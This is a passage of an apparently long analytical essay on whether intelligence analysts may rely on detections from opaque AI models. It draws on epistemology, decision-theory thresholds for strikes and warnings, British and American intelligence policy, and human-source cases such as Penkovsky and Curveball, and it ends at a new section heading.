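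The precedent supports relying on good tests, which are hard to obtain in intelligence. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to a treatment by chance, so that the groups do not differ systematically in other ways. Wu and Zhang's two groups did differ systematically in other ways. Doctors can also follow their patients to see who recovers, but an agency may never learn what was on the forest road. A trial can measure whether patients benefit, while a model's error rates measure only the accuracy of its labels.

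### Norman and Truetemp

The classic objection to reliabilism concerns people who don't know that their beliefs come from a reliable process. In a 1980 example by Laurence BonJour, Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right, but he has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he has a hunch that the American president is in New York, and he believes it. BonJour argued, as Beddor recounts, that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason for that belief, and if he doesn't, he has no reason to trust the hunch.

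Keith Lehrer imagines a man called Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants a very accurate thermometer and a device that turns its readings into thoughts about the temperature. The thoughts are accurate, but he does not know where they come from. An analyst who sees "missile launcher, 0.93" and knows nothing about the model is in much the same position, even if the model is excellent.

A reliabilist could accept that Norman's belief is justified, however strange it seems, or could add the condition that the believer must have no good reason to doubt the process. Norman arguably fails this condition, because he knows that people do not normally learn where a president is from hunches. Beddor is cautiously optimistic about combining reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that justification depends on the believer's evidence. Durán and Formanek similarly require researchers to give reasons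 for trusting the methods they use to check a simulation. Those methods may need checking in turn, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Suppose instead that Norman had written down 500 hunches, checked them against the newspapers and found that 490 were right. He still could not explain his power, but he would have an ordinary reason to believe the next hunch. BonJour's objection was that Norman had no such reason, so it would no longer apply. An analyst with a sound test report is in the same position. The argument for relying on a record therefore does not depend on reliabilism, since an evidentialist can also accept the report as evidence.

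The two theories still differ over an analyst who has never seen the report. A strict reliabilist could say that this analyst's belief is justified, but that would be of little use in finished intelligence, where ICD 203 expects the analyst to describe the quality of sources and methods. Even the Norman with the notebook would have little reason to trust a hunch about a missile brigade if all 500 of his recorded hunches were about American politicians.

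### Practical judgement

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) consider how people, especially soldiers, should use systems that nobody can explain. They argue that an experienced operator can get to know an opaque system much as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning what it does well and how it behaves near its limits. In their view, explanation tools may help with this but cannot replace judgement. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but not take into account that he is bathing, a fact that could lead a commander to hold fire.

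So far this favours using opaque systems, but by default Wood and Rebera would not deploy them. They make an exception when a system is expected to improve matters, particularly when commanders would otherwise exhaust their capacity for sound decisions. In their example, a commander can deal with an enemy build-up but expects to be overwhelmed if a new front opens, and neither her colleagues nor more predictable software can take on enough of the work. She might then let an opaque system analyse some of the surveillance data. Wood and Rebera say she should not use it unless she has at least a minimal understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be.

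She would learn about a model's mistakes from its error record, but not how it works, so they ask for more than the record, though not for an explanation of every output. Their exception could be very broad in intelligence work, because an agency that collects far more images than its analysts can examine could claim to be always in this commander's position.

They present no experiment showing that operators develop an accurate feel for opaque systems. A dog handler may find out many times a day whether the dog was right, but an imagery analyst may rarely get such feedback on a model. Participants in the hotel-review experiment usually trusted themselves over a more accurate system. An analyst who feels that a detection is sound, but has never checked how often such feelings are right, is relying on something like Norman's clairvoyance.

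### When an analyst may rely on a detection

On this view, an analyst may believe that a vehicle on a forest road is a launcher without knowing why the model flagged it, provided that the model's record is good and applies to this case. Testers must have checked the detections against ground truth, using the same version of the model on images with similar terrain, weather and cameras. They must report the false alarm rate as well as the sensitivity, and the analyst needs at least a rough idea of how common launchers are in the area. Rare targets are also harder to test for, because it is difficult to find enough known cases.

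The testers also need to have looked for the equivalent of black hats. If every launcher in the test came from one satellite and every lorry from another, the model may have learned to tell the satellites apart. An independent team could check this by repeating the test on images it had gathered itself. Durán would also require that imagery specialists had helped define the categories and had a chance to dispute the results.

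The analyst must have seen this evidence, at least in summary, and must have no particular reason to distrust the detection. An intercept about a timber convoy due that morning would be such a reason, and so would signs that the enemy was using decoys. Goldman once suggested that a process's reliability might count only in places that nobody has deliberately arranged to fit or conflict with the beliefs it produces. An army that puts out decoys is arranging the forest road in this way.

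Neither Goldman nor Durán says how accurate a model must be. An analyst can partly avoid the question by claiming only as much as the record supports. If about 70% of the model's flags in similar places are correct, and nothing else is known about the vehicle, the analyst could write that it is "likely" to be a launcher, but not "very likely". The record supports only the label, so the analyst would need other evidence to say that the brigade has moved its missiles forward.

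## The view that permitted use should depend on stage and stakes

How accurate a model needs to be depends partly on how analysts use its detections, and a third view treats that use as the main consideration. Under this view, analysts could freely use an unexplained detection to decide where to look. They could include it in a report if they labelled it as a model's detection, but in finished intelligence it could support a judgement only alongside further evidence. A strike, or any other step with grave consequences, would require still stronger evidence.

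### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

The reasoning comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Let p be the probability that the flagged vehicle on the forest road is a launcher. Let W be the loss from wrongly acting on the flag when the vehicle is a lorry, and M the loss from missing a launcher by ignoring the flag. Each loss is how much worse things turn out than if the analyst had chosen correctly.

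Acting goes wrong only if the vehicle is not a launcher, so its expected cost (the cost multiplied by its probability) is (1 − p) × W. The expected cost of ignoring the flag is p × M. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to

p ÷ (1 − p) > W ÷ M

The analyst should act when the odds that the detection is right (the left-hand side) exceed the harm from acting wrongly divided by the harm from failing to act. The ratios below are illustrative.

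| Use of the detection | Cost of acting wrongly to cost of failing to act | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A second look at the image | 1 to 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| A reported judgement that a launcher was there | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A grave action, such as a strike | 10 to 1 | about 91% |

Missing a launcher could lead to deaths, whereas an unnecessary second look wastes only a minute. In a report, a false detection misleads colleagues about as badly as the omission of a real launcher. A strike on a timber lorry mistaken for a launcher kills the driver and cannot be reversed.

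People will disagree about these ratios, but the threshold for a strike does not change very much. It would be 83% if hitting a lorry were five times as bad as letting a launcher go, and 95% if it were twenty times as bad.

### One vehicle at three thresholds

Suppose one in 2,000 vehicles in the area is a launcher, and the model flags 90% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles. A flagged vehicle then has about a 2.2% chance of being a launcher, which is low but more than twenty times the threshold for a second look. Before the flag, the chance was 0.05%, too low to justify spending a minute on the vehicle.

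The analyst then studies a sharper image. If analysts recognise 90% of launchers in such images and mistake 1% of other vehicles for launchers, a positive identification multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the probability to about 67%. The analyst can now report a launcher, but a commander should not strike. An intercept that was ten times as likely to turn up with a missile unit on the road as without one would raise the probability to about 95%, which is enough for a strike. This arithmetic works only if the same vehicles do not tend to fool the model, the analyst and whoever interpreted the intercept.

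A second look takes little time, but many of them together can take more time than analysts have. If this model scanned 100,000 vehicles a day, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 of them, and checking each of those flags for a minute would take more than 33 hours. An agency with two imagery analysts on the task would have to ignore some flags or raise the model's threshold. Time spent on needless second looks would then leave other things unexamined.

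### Whether further evidence is always necessary

The inequality has no term for explanation. Learning why the model flagged the vehicle matters only if it changes p, as it would if the model turned out to have responded to tyre tracks. Someone who thinks analysts must be able to account for their judgements could reply that W should include the harm of being unable to do so. That would raise the threshold, but it would not rule out unexplained detections.

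Under the inequality, a flag alone would meet even the threshold for a strike if 95 in 100 of the model's flags on similar roads were correct. The middle view requires more evidence because flags for rare targets are seldom that reliable, and because p is only an estimate. A bad estimate does little harm when the decision is whether to look again. If the true chance of a launcher were 0.5% instead of 2.2%, a second look would still be worthwhile. But a commander who thinks the chance is 95% when it is really 85% will order a strike that the rule forbids.

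The requirement for further evidence is therefore best understood as a rule of thumb for models whose accuracy is uncertain. Someone who favours relying on tested records could fairly ask to exempt a model with a long record on similar roads, at least for a reported judgement. For a strike, the record would have to establish the model's precision to within a few percentage points.

It is also unclear who should decide how bad each kind of error would be. How bad it would be to miss a launcher is partly a political question, and under ICD 203 analysts should stay independent of political considerations. They can avoid answering that question by reporting the probability and leaving the minister or commander to weigh the consequences. An analyst with good grounds for the figure can write that there is about a two-in-three chance of a launcher, whatever anyone later decides to do. The 50% threshold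 then applies only to a flat statement that a launcher was there.

### Warning

Warning intelligence, which is intelligence about possible attacks, is a difficult case for the middle view because an attack may come before analysts can gather more evidence.

Suppose the flagged launcher could hit an air base whose commander can disperse the aircraft. If a needless dispersal costs one-fiftieth as much as losing the aircraft on the ground, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The unexplained flag, at 2.2%, just clears it. But the commander could also wait for another satellite image. Assume that the image would settle the matter, and let q be the probability that a real launcher would fire before it arrived. Waiting has an expected cost of p × q × M, so the commander should disperse the aircraft immediately only when

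p ÷ (1 − p) > W ÷ (q × M)

If there is a one-in-ten chance that the launcher would fire first, the threshold rises to about 17%, and the commander should wait. If a real launcher would almost certainly fire within the hour, q is close to 1 and the threshold falls back to about 2%. Always requiring further evidence would therefore be a bad rule for warning.

If analysts issued alerts based on a 2.2% chance, about 98 in 100 would be false, and after a few dozen false alerts the commander might stop dispersing the aircraft. W should include this loss of trust, which would raise the threshold for acting. A less disruptive response, such as putting crews on standby, could be justified at a lower probability.

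A false warning can also alarm the other side. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill that would codify ICD 203, would commission research into how agencies' use of AI might contribute to unintended escalation. The scenarios it lists include automated classification of imagery and "time-constrained uses that do not allow for independent verification".

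### What British officials would act on

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues examined how senior British officials respond to intelligence derived from AI. They worked for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, one of the bodies that assess intelligence for ministers.

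Between June 2023 and January 2024, the team held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to election security. The officials received assessments based on outputs from a fictional but technically plausible classification model.

They thought such outputs were useful for starting an investigation and deciding what to collect next, but not enough on their own for high-stakes action. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for interpretable corroboration. They were generally more willing to trust AI to identify an event than to work out its cause, so they might accept a model's detection of a launcher but not its account of why the brigade had moved.

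A minority of officials wanted technical details, such as how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and how it had performed in earlier use. Others struggled to take part. One knew so little about AI that they "didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". People with technical knowledge dominated parts of the discussion.

The officials' preferences fit the middle view closely, but the exercise did not test whether those preferences lead to better decisions. Participants examined the AI-derived material much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. If they would have accepted a human source with a similar record after fewer questions, they were responding to the kind of source as well as the chance of error. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledged that officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The exercise took place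 in January 2024, and the team expected demands for assurance to fall as AI became more familiar. The exercise covered only strategic decisions, so it is weak evidence about tactical uses such as targeting.

Hughes and colleagues also argued that analysts who ignored useful AI tools could fall short of Britain's analytical standards, which call for comprehensive assessments. One participant in their study warned of an "intelligence failure" if agencies could not use AI on their growing volumes of data. But the team saw a risk that a model tuned too closely to familiar patterns would keep sending analysts back to the same places. A launcher hidden in a new way might then go unnoticed, so even using a detection only to direct attention carries some risk.

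### A confidence rating and accreditation

To help ministers judge such material, Hughes and colleagues proposed condensing a model's technical record in stages. An analyst would start with the model's error rates, precision and sensitivity at different thresholds, and the origins of the model and its training data. The analyst would reduce these to the model's accuracy and consistency over time, then combine the two into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help the analyst choose a term from the probability yardstick and write the accompanying statement of confidence.

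A single rating would be easy to use but could hide how reliable a model is in the conditions the analyst faces. Suppose one model's flags are correct 70% of the time in every terrain tested, while another's are correct 95% of the time in desert and 45% in forest. With equal numbers of flags from desert and forest, both models would average 70%, but only the first model's flags would clear the 50% threshold on a forest road. The rating would also affect both likelihood and confidence, which British and American standards keep separate.

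The study recommended giving officials the technical details on request and offering short expert briefings before major decisions. It also recommended a formal accreditation programme, because the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems at the time. The programme would check each system's robustness, security, transparency and record of bias. Each organisation would then decide whether the system suited a particular problem, taking into account whether its detections would prompt a second look or support a finished judgement.

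Any such approval would need regular renewal. Hughes and colleagues cited research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as incoming data drifted from the data they were trained on.

The team also asked PHIA for guidance on when an assessment should disclose the use of AI. Participants generally thought that most final products needed only a statement that AI had played a part, and that a minor role might not need mentioning. The Common Analytical Standards that PHIA published 11 months later make this statement optional, while the middle view would require it whenever analysts report an unexplained detection.

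### American rules on approving a model

In the United States, ODNI's directive ICD 505 requires each intelligence agency to have a process for approving an AI system for a given use and for checking that the system is appropriate for it. An agency could therefore approve the launcher model for cueing and require a separate decision before its detections went straight into reports. Agencies must also register their models, audit them periodically and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance. But the directive does not set a minimum accuracy for any use.

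ICD 505 took its restrictions on particular uses from NSM-25, a presidential memorandum of October 2024, and its companion framework. Agencies had to follow the minimum risk practices in those documents or issue a waiver and report it, normally within three days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 that June, which left this part of the directive without its original basis.

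The new memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but not for AI that people can explain. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required under given conditions. Testers can measure this, so the memorandum is closer to the view that a record of tested performance is enough. The White House gave officials 90 days to issue a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the memorandum did not directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires.

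The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps, has its own approval process. In September 2024, it announced that it was starting a pilot programme to accredit imagery models by evaluating how their developers had built and tested them (NGA, 2024). ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a later campaign that invites companies to submit their computer vision models to a 90-day validation process.

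Accreditation of this kind gives an analyst some reason to trust the test results. It does not show that a flag on the forest road is probably correct, because that also depends on the terrain and how rare launchers are there.

### American practice in cueing and reporting

In a podcast on Audioboom, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as NGA's director, described the agency's use of cueing, in which an algorithm searches and sorts images and prompts a person to look at the ones that seem important. In the *Whitworth transcript* (2024), he said the agency had used computer vision for decades and could now train models to search images that nobody was looking at. ICD 505 covers the approval of such models, but analytic standards do not apply to a prompt to look at an image.

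NGA also sends out some reports that no person has prepared. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth said the agency labels every AI-generated product "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He added that "no human hands" take part in the template or its dissemination. At other agencies, the notice that ICD 505 requires for AI-produced data serves a similar purpose.

These labels satisfy the middle view's condition for reporting, but readers cannot tell from them how likely a detection is to be right unless the error rates are also available. A product in which 2% of the detections were correct could carry the same "machine-generated" label as one in which 95% were. Fully automatic reporting makes more sense for common objects, such as ships in a busy port, than for rare ones, because a far larger share of the flags will be correct.

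Section 703 of the Senate bill would address part of this problem. The agencies' chief AI officers would study whether to identify intelligence that AI has generated or materially changed, and how to keep that identification with the material as others use it. They would also have to ensure that testing methods remain "commensurate with the capabilities and impacts" of the systems, which comes close to making the required evidence depend on the stakes.

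### American practice in finished intelligence

The most specific rule for finished intelligence is ICS 206-01, ODNI's December 2024 standard on citing public and commercial information. It includes instructions for citing AI classification models, which sort items into categories as the launcher model does, and it covers all-source analysis as well as open-source reporting, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk reported that it also contains detailed guidance on assessing a source's credibility and an instruction for agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data.

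If an analyst's assessment used a company model's detection of the launcher in a commercial satellite image, this standard would probably require a citation. The standard does not seem to cover a detection by an agency's own model in a secret image, but ICD 206, ODNI's broader directive on sourcing, would still apply. It requires finished products to contain sourcing information, with limited exceptions. One permitted form is a summary statement about the sources, which could include the model's error rates. A citation shows where a detection came from, but the middle view requires further evidence before a detection can support a finished judgement.

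The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is bringing AI into both the early and late stages of analysis. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). In the coming years, AI "coworkers" will help analysts sort material and will flag trends for people to review. They will also help draft key judgements (the main conclusions of an assessment) and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis said the tools would not do analysts' thinking for them, although he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

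Flagging a trend for review is cueing, and a mistaken flag at that stage does little harm. A drafted key judgement is much closer to reaching the decision-maker. If the drafting tool turned the launcher detection into a confident sentence, the analyst reviewing the draft would need to know that the sentence depended on an unexplained flag.

The CIA also wants to introduce new tools faster. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026), the agency's director, said it had made nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months and aimed to complete most of them within six months. Previously, buying a system and assessing its security often took three years or more. He promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct", but added that only people could decide which path to follow.

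Faster buying leaves less time to build a tested record before a model enters use. On the middle view, the agency could still use a new model for cueing straight away, and analysts would add to its record by checking its flags. That record would include the model's false alarms but few of its misses, unless analysts also checked a sample of the images it had not flagged.

### American practice in targeting

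The Senate bill's most detailed labelling rules cover intelligence that could inform lethal targeting. Section 706 would require a prominent label stating that AI was used, which model was used and for what task. The label would also name someone who could answer questions about the system's performance, but it would not have to give an error rate. It would have to stay visible to everyone who later handled the material. Section 702 would order a review of AI in targeting, including whether people must check its outputs before agencies distribute them. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 in May 2026 to send the bill to the full Senate.

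Insurance Journal, citing Bloomberg News, reported that revised Pentagon principles in June 2026 opened the way for wider use of AI in selecting battle targets. Under these principles, AI would initiate an action while a person monitored it, whereas previously a person took the first step. A commander who doubted that the vehicle was a launcher could once prevent a strike by doing nothing, but now the person monitoring the system might have to intervene in time to stop it.

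## Whether trust in protected human sources is a precedent

Analysts already rely on human sources they may not identify or question directly. Suppose an agent inside a foreign army tells an intelligence officer that a brigade has moved its missile launchers into a forest. The all-source analyst who reads the report usually doesn't know the agent's name and can question him only through the agency that runs him, if at all. The analyst gets a short description of the agent's access and past reliability, and may use the report in finished intelligence on that basis. Someone who favours relying on tested records could ask why a detection model with a good record should face a stricter rule.

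The comparison fits a broad view of intelligence work. In *AI and Expertise*, an article published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a delegation by decision-makers of "their senses and sense-making". A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so case officers recruit people who have access to them. A military planner cannot inspect the enemy's missiles, so satellites photograph them. On this description, using a detection model is another such delegation. But delegating is sensible only after finding out how far to trust the person or system involved, and agencies have procedures for doing that with human agents.

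### How an agency vouches for a source

A case officer recruits an agent, meets him and writes up what the agent says. The agency then issues a report that describes the source without identifying him. Such a source is compartmented, meaning only the cleared people on a short list know who he is. Everyone else depends on source validation, the agency's own checks on the agent and on the route his information took.

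The British Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review, describes these checks. Validators ask whether everyone along the chain quoted the agent correctly, whether he could have learned what he claims to know, and whether he understood it. They also consider whether he wants money or to impress, whether he is inventing things, and whether the other side controls him. Generally only the agency that collected the intelligence can do this work, but the Committee thought it must include auditors who judge a case regardless of how valuable its reports appear.

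The Committee said that validating the process is not usually an issue for satellite images, although deception is still a danger. Detection models weaken this distinction between images and agents. Even if the picture of the forest road is not in doubt, somebody still has to validate the further process that produced the label "missile launcher".

Many military and police organisations grade reports with a letter and a number, often called the Admiralty or NATO system. The letter grades the source, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. The number grades the information, from 1 when other sources confirm it to 5 when it is improbable, with 6 when nobody can judge its truth. The two grades should be independent, so an improbable rumour from an excellent agent can be graded A5 and a confirmed report from a habitual liar E1.

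If an agency graded the launcher detection this way, it would base the letter on the model's tested record and the number on how well the detection fitted other evidence about the road, and would not base either grade on the score of 0.93.

People who use the system tend to conflate the two grades. Baker, McKendry and Mace, who studied ratings from American army exercises in the 1960s, found that most paired matching levels, such as B with 2 or C with 3. In 1975, Michael Samet asked American army intelligence officers how likely reports with various grades were to be true, and the number influenced their answers more than the letter did. Matching the grades would cause problems with detections, because raters would tend to give a favourable number to every vehicle a well-tested model flagged, including one that an intercept suggested was a timber lorry.

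### Oleg Penkovsky

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, is a good example of how much trust a protected source can earn. He spied for the United States and Britain, and the Soviets shot him for it in 1963, according to CIA's *Lt. Col. Oleg Penkovsky*. CIA's *The Essential Facts of the Penkovskiy Case* (1963) counts more than 8,000 pages of translated reporting from two years of work, mostly highly classified Soviet Ministry of Defence documents, and notes his strong motive for working against the Soviet regime.

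Codewords concealed the source of Penkovsky's material. IRONBARK covered most of the documents he photographed, and *Penkovsky, Oleg (Col.)*, an entry in the researchers' index Mary's Database, lists CHICKADEE as another. Readers who saw material under both codewords could have mistaken him for two sources that agreed.

CIA analysts were still using the documents a decade later, and by then they could check much of the content (Parkinson, 1972, *Penkovskiy's Legacy and Strategic Research*). The documents sorted Soviet divisions into three classes of readiness, and ten years of other evidence supported this. Soviet officers had written that the ground forces needed mobile anti-aircraft missiles. American analysts then watched for these missiles and first saw them in 1964. Another article claimed that large units could mobilise in 10 to 12 days. Parkinson thought later information broadly agreed,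 although the partial mobilisation before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia took about two and a half weeks.

A genuine document from a reliable agent could still mislead. One of the earliest IRONBARK articles called for nuclear strikes that would all but destroy the NATO countries before Soviet ground forces advanced through them. Only two other writers in the collection endorsed this strategy, and a wide range of senior officers argued against it. Parkinson could tell that the article took an extreme position in an unofficial debate because he had the rest of the collection. An analyst who had seen only that article might have mistaken it for the Soviet war plan, even though Penkovsky had misreported nothing.

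Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, believed that the Soviets had planted Penkovsky, partly because he did not name any Soviet agents in the West. The later evidence that matched Penkovsky's documents counts against this theory, because the Soviets would have had to give away thousands of pages of accurate military secrets to support the deception.

Penkovsky's case supports relying on protected sources, but much of the trust in him rested on documents that analysts could examine themselves. The Committee of Privy Counsellors noted that documentary evidence is often more compelling than the best oral report. A detection is like one of his documents if the analyst can see eight wheels and a missile canister in the image. If trees hide half the vehicle, the detection is more like an agent's spoken claim, and the analyst has to rely on whoever validated the model.

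### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that handled human sources. The service circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the Germans refused to certify his information or release the original transcripts, and only one American official had met him.

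Defense HUMINT considered itself a conduit for the reports and left validation to the analysts who read them. But the analysts could only check whether the source's story was consistent, technically plausible and compatible with the access he claimed. He did well on those tests. His descriptions were detailed, and American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work, though this was not evidence that anyone had built it.

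Several warnings reached the CIA. The American who met Curveball in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001, the Germans considered him "out of control" and could not find him. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile factories used. Analysts suggested that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive the satellites. In April 2002, another foreign service said that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he reported.

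In October 2002, American agencies nevertheless stated with "high confidence" in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the judgement about mobile factories to multiple sources. Three sources besides Curveball had each provided a single report, and Defense HUMINT had already issued a notice calling one of them a fabricator. The estimate described Curveball as "credible", which apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible. A reader who didn't know this would have taken the word as a judgement of his general reliability.

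After the invasion, investigators interviewed his former supervisors and learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. Travel records then showed that he had been outside Iraq during a fatal accident he claimed to have been present at in one of the factories. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency recalled his reporting that May. Two CIA analysts who had questioned his reliability lost their positions for "causing waves", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

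Curveball had a long file but no tested record, because nobody had independently confirmed his central claims. Likewise, a model that has flagged 100 vehicles as launchers has no tested record if nobody has found out what they were. The division of responsibility in his case could also recur. If a company supplies a model, one agency runs it and another agency's analysts receive the flags, each may assume that somebody else has tested it.

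### The British report of September 2002

On 11 September 2002, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) issued a report from what it called "a new source on trial". The source claimed that Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agents and was building further facilities. The British government was then preparing a public dossier on Iraqi weapons, which it published on 24 September. SIS hoped the source would soon provide much more, so it showed the report to very few people.

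Brian Jones led the Defence Intelligence Staff's technical branch for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He and his staff thought some of the dossier's language was too certain. On 19 September he wrote that they had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had continued to produce chemical agent since 1998, although they judged that it probably had. His managers told him that a report he was not allowed to see justified the wording.

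The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that Jones and his staff were among the few people in British intelligence able to make an all-round technical judgement of the report. SIS's own technical experts had given only a preliminary view. A second report from the same source, issued on 23 September, mentioned chemical agent in glass containers. In early October, someone pointed out to SIS that chemical munitions did not typically use glass, and that the film *The Rock* had inaccurately shown nerve agent in glass beads.

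SIS withdrew both reports in July 2003, after their supposed source denied having supplied the information. *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of the official inquiry into the war, records that Prime Minister Tony Blair and his defence secretary learned of the withdrawal only through the Butler Review.

SIS had good reasons to hide the source's identity, but the Committee saw no insurmountable obstacle to showing the specialists what he had said. It recommended that agencies always look for a way to show technical reports to the most expert analysts available. An agency could follow the same rule with the launcher detection by letting specialists in missile vehicles examine the image and the test results, even if it had to keep the model's design secret. If they gave reasons for thinking the vehicle was a lorry, a manager should not overrule them by citing a model whose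 record they had never seen.

### How a model compares with an agent

**Motive.** Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that agents usually spy for money or ideology, or because of compromise or ego. They may fabricate reports because they have lost their access, fear dismissal, want more pay or are working for the other side. The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to gain permanent asylum. One of the main reasons for distrusting agents therefore doesn't apply to a detection model, which has no such motives, but the people who supply it do have motives. A company that wants a contract may choose test images on which its model does well, so validators should examine the company's interests much as they would an agent's.

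**Access.** Validators often struggle to establish whether an agent was in a position to know something. With an image, they can usually establish when and where the satellite took it, and whether it is sharp enough to distinguish a launcher from a lorry. Using a model outside the conditions of its tests raises a different problem, because a good record in desert may be a poor guide to its performance in forest. The Committee of Privy Counsellors identified a similar problem with agents. SIS had asked agents with good records to report on matters well beyond their usual territory, and their reports became more speculative. One established source, whose information on other subjects had checked out, passed on claims about chemical and biological weapons from a new contact, and SIS later had serious doubts about them.

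Although the analyst cannot question a protected agent, a case officer usually can. The officer may ask how the agent knows that the launchers moved, then check whether he was on duty that day. Curveball's story collapsed soon after the CIA could question him in this way. A detection model cannot answer such questions, but engineers can test it, for example by painting the cylinder on the vehicle's back out of the image and seeing whether the score falls. Such tests may show what affected the score, but only if the engineers think of the right one.

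A defender of the comparison could reply that a case officer cannot see into an agent's mind either, and may believe a fluent liar. That is true, but an agent's answers, unlike the label "missile launcher", contain further claims that people can check. If an agent says he watched the launchers leave from the barracks gate, for example, a satellite image may show that the gate was closed.

Agencies may also start using models to validate agents. Mulligan recommends AI for this purpose and cites a system that used facial movements, gaze and head position to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. He expects it to be less accurate in the field. Even if it stayed 98% accurate for both groups, and one agent in 20 was lying, about 28% of the agents it flagged would be telling the truth. A case officer who could not explain a flag would then face the same problem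 as the imagery analyst, and trust in agents would partly depend on trust in unexplained detections.

**Past reports.** A model can have a clear advantage over an agent here, because testers can run it on thousands of images with known contents, then repeat the test after changing the camera or the season. An agency may be able to confirm only a handful of an agent's reports. If it has checked ten and all were correct, he could still plausibly be wrong about a quarter of the time. The advantage disappears if the agency has very few images of real launchers, or if the test images are easier than the ones analysts need help with.

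**The spread of errors.** Suppose 20 agents each watch one road, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a launcher each day. Together they average one false report a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million. Suppose instead that one model watches all 20 roads, and on 5% of days snow makes it mistake a lorry on every road for a launcher. The average is still one false report a day, but on one day in 20 the model will falsely report launchers on all 20 roads, which could look like preparation for war.

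A single human source can also introduce errors into many reports. Curveball alone provided almost 100 reports, and two sources supplied about two-thirds of the SIS reports on Iraqi weapons that circulated in 2002. A faulty model could repeat its errors in every place an agency watches. An agent cannot go back and observe the same events again, but engineers who found the model's fault could correct it and rerun the model on the stored images.

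Persuasive presentation may help errors spread further. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI-written assessments because they sound authoritative, and may pass on an illusion of understanding when they share their work. The warning is about systems that write text, and a label with a score is less persuasive than a fluent argument. It would become more relevant if a text-writing system turned the label into a paragraph.

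### What the precedent allows

Neither Curveball nor the September report can justify relying on a model, because in both cases agencies failed to follow their own standards. Under those standards, an analyst may use information without knowing exactly where it came from if someone with closer access has checked the source and can vouch for it.

Trust in protected human sources is a good precedent for a model that is opaque only to its user. If the supplier keeps the model's rules secret, an engineer with access to them can vouch for a detection much as a case officer vouches for an agent's report. The analyst would not need to see the rules, just as analysts do not need to know an agent's name.

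The precedent is weaker for a neural network that nobody can explain, because nobody can question it as a case officer questions an agent. Testing would have to make up for this, and it may be able to, since a model can be tested on far more cases than an agent can. But the justification would then come from the tests, not from the practice of trusting agents.

Either kind of model should at least meet the conditions that agencies set for human sources. A new model should start "on trial", whatever its supplier promises, and auditors with no stake in its success should check its record. The agency should also tell readers what that record covers. For the vehicle on the forest road, a useful source description might read: "A detection model identified this vehicle as a missile launcher. In our tests on similar roads in summer, about 70% of its launcher detections were correct. We have not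 tested it in snow."

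## Whether reliance on specialist technical processing is a precedent

Analysts have long accepted results from sensors whose processing they could not reproduce. A report that a country has tested a 10-kiloton nuclear device underground depends on seismic recordings from which few all-source analysts could estimate the yield. They also take specialists' word that a radar echo was a missile, or that a soil sample contained nerve agent. Someone who favours relying on tested records could argue that a detection model is another such instrument.

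The comparison with specialist processing avoids some weaknesses of the comparison with human agents, because instruments have no motives and engineers can test them repeatedly. But it depends on what specialists can do when a reading looks wrong. One dispute over such a reading, a flash that an American satellite detected in 1979, has an unusually full public record.

### From a flash of light to a reported explosion

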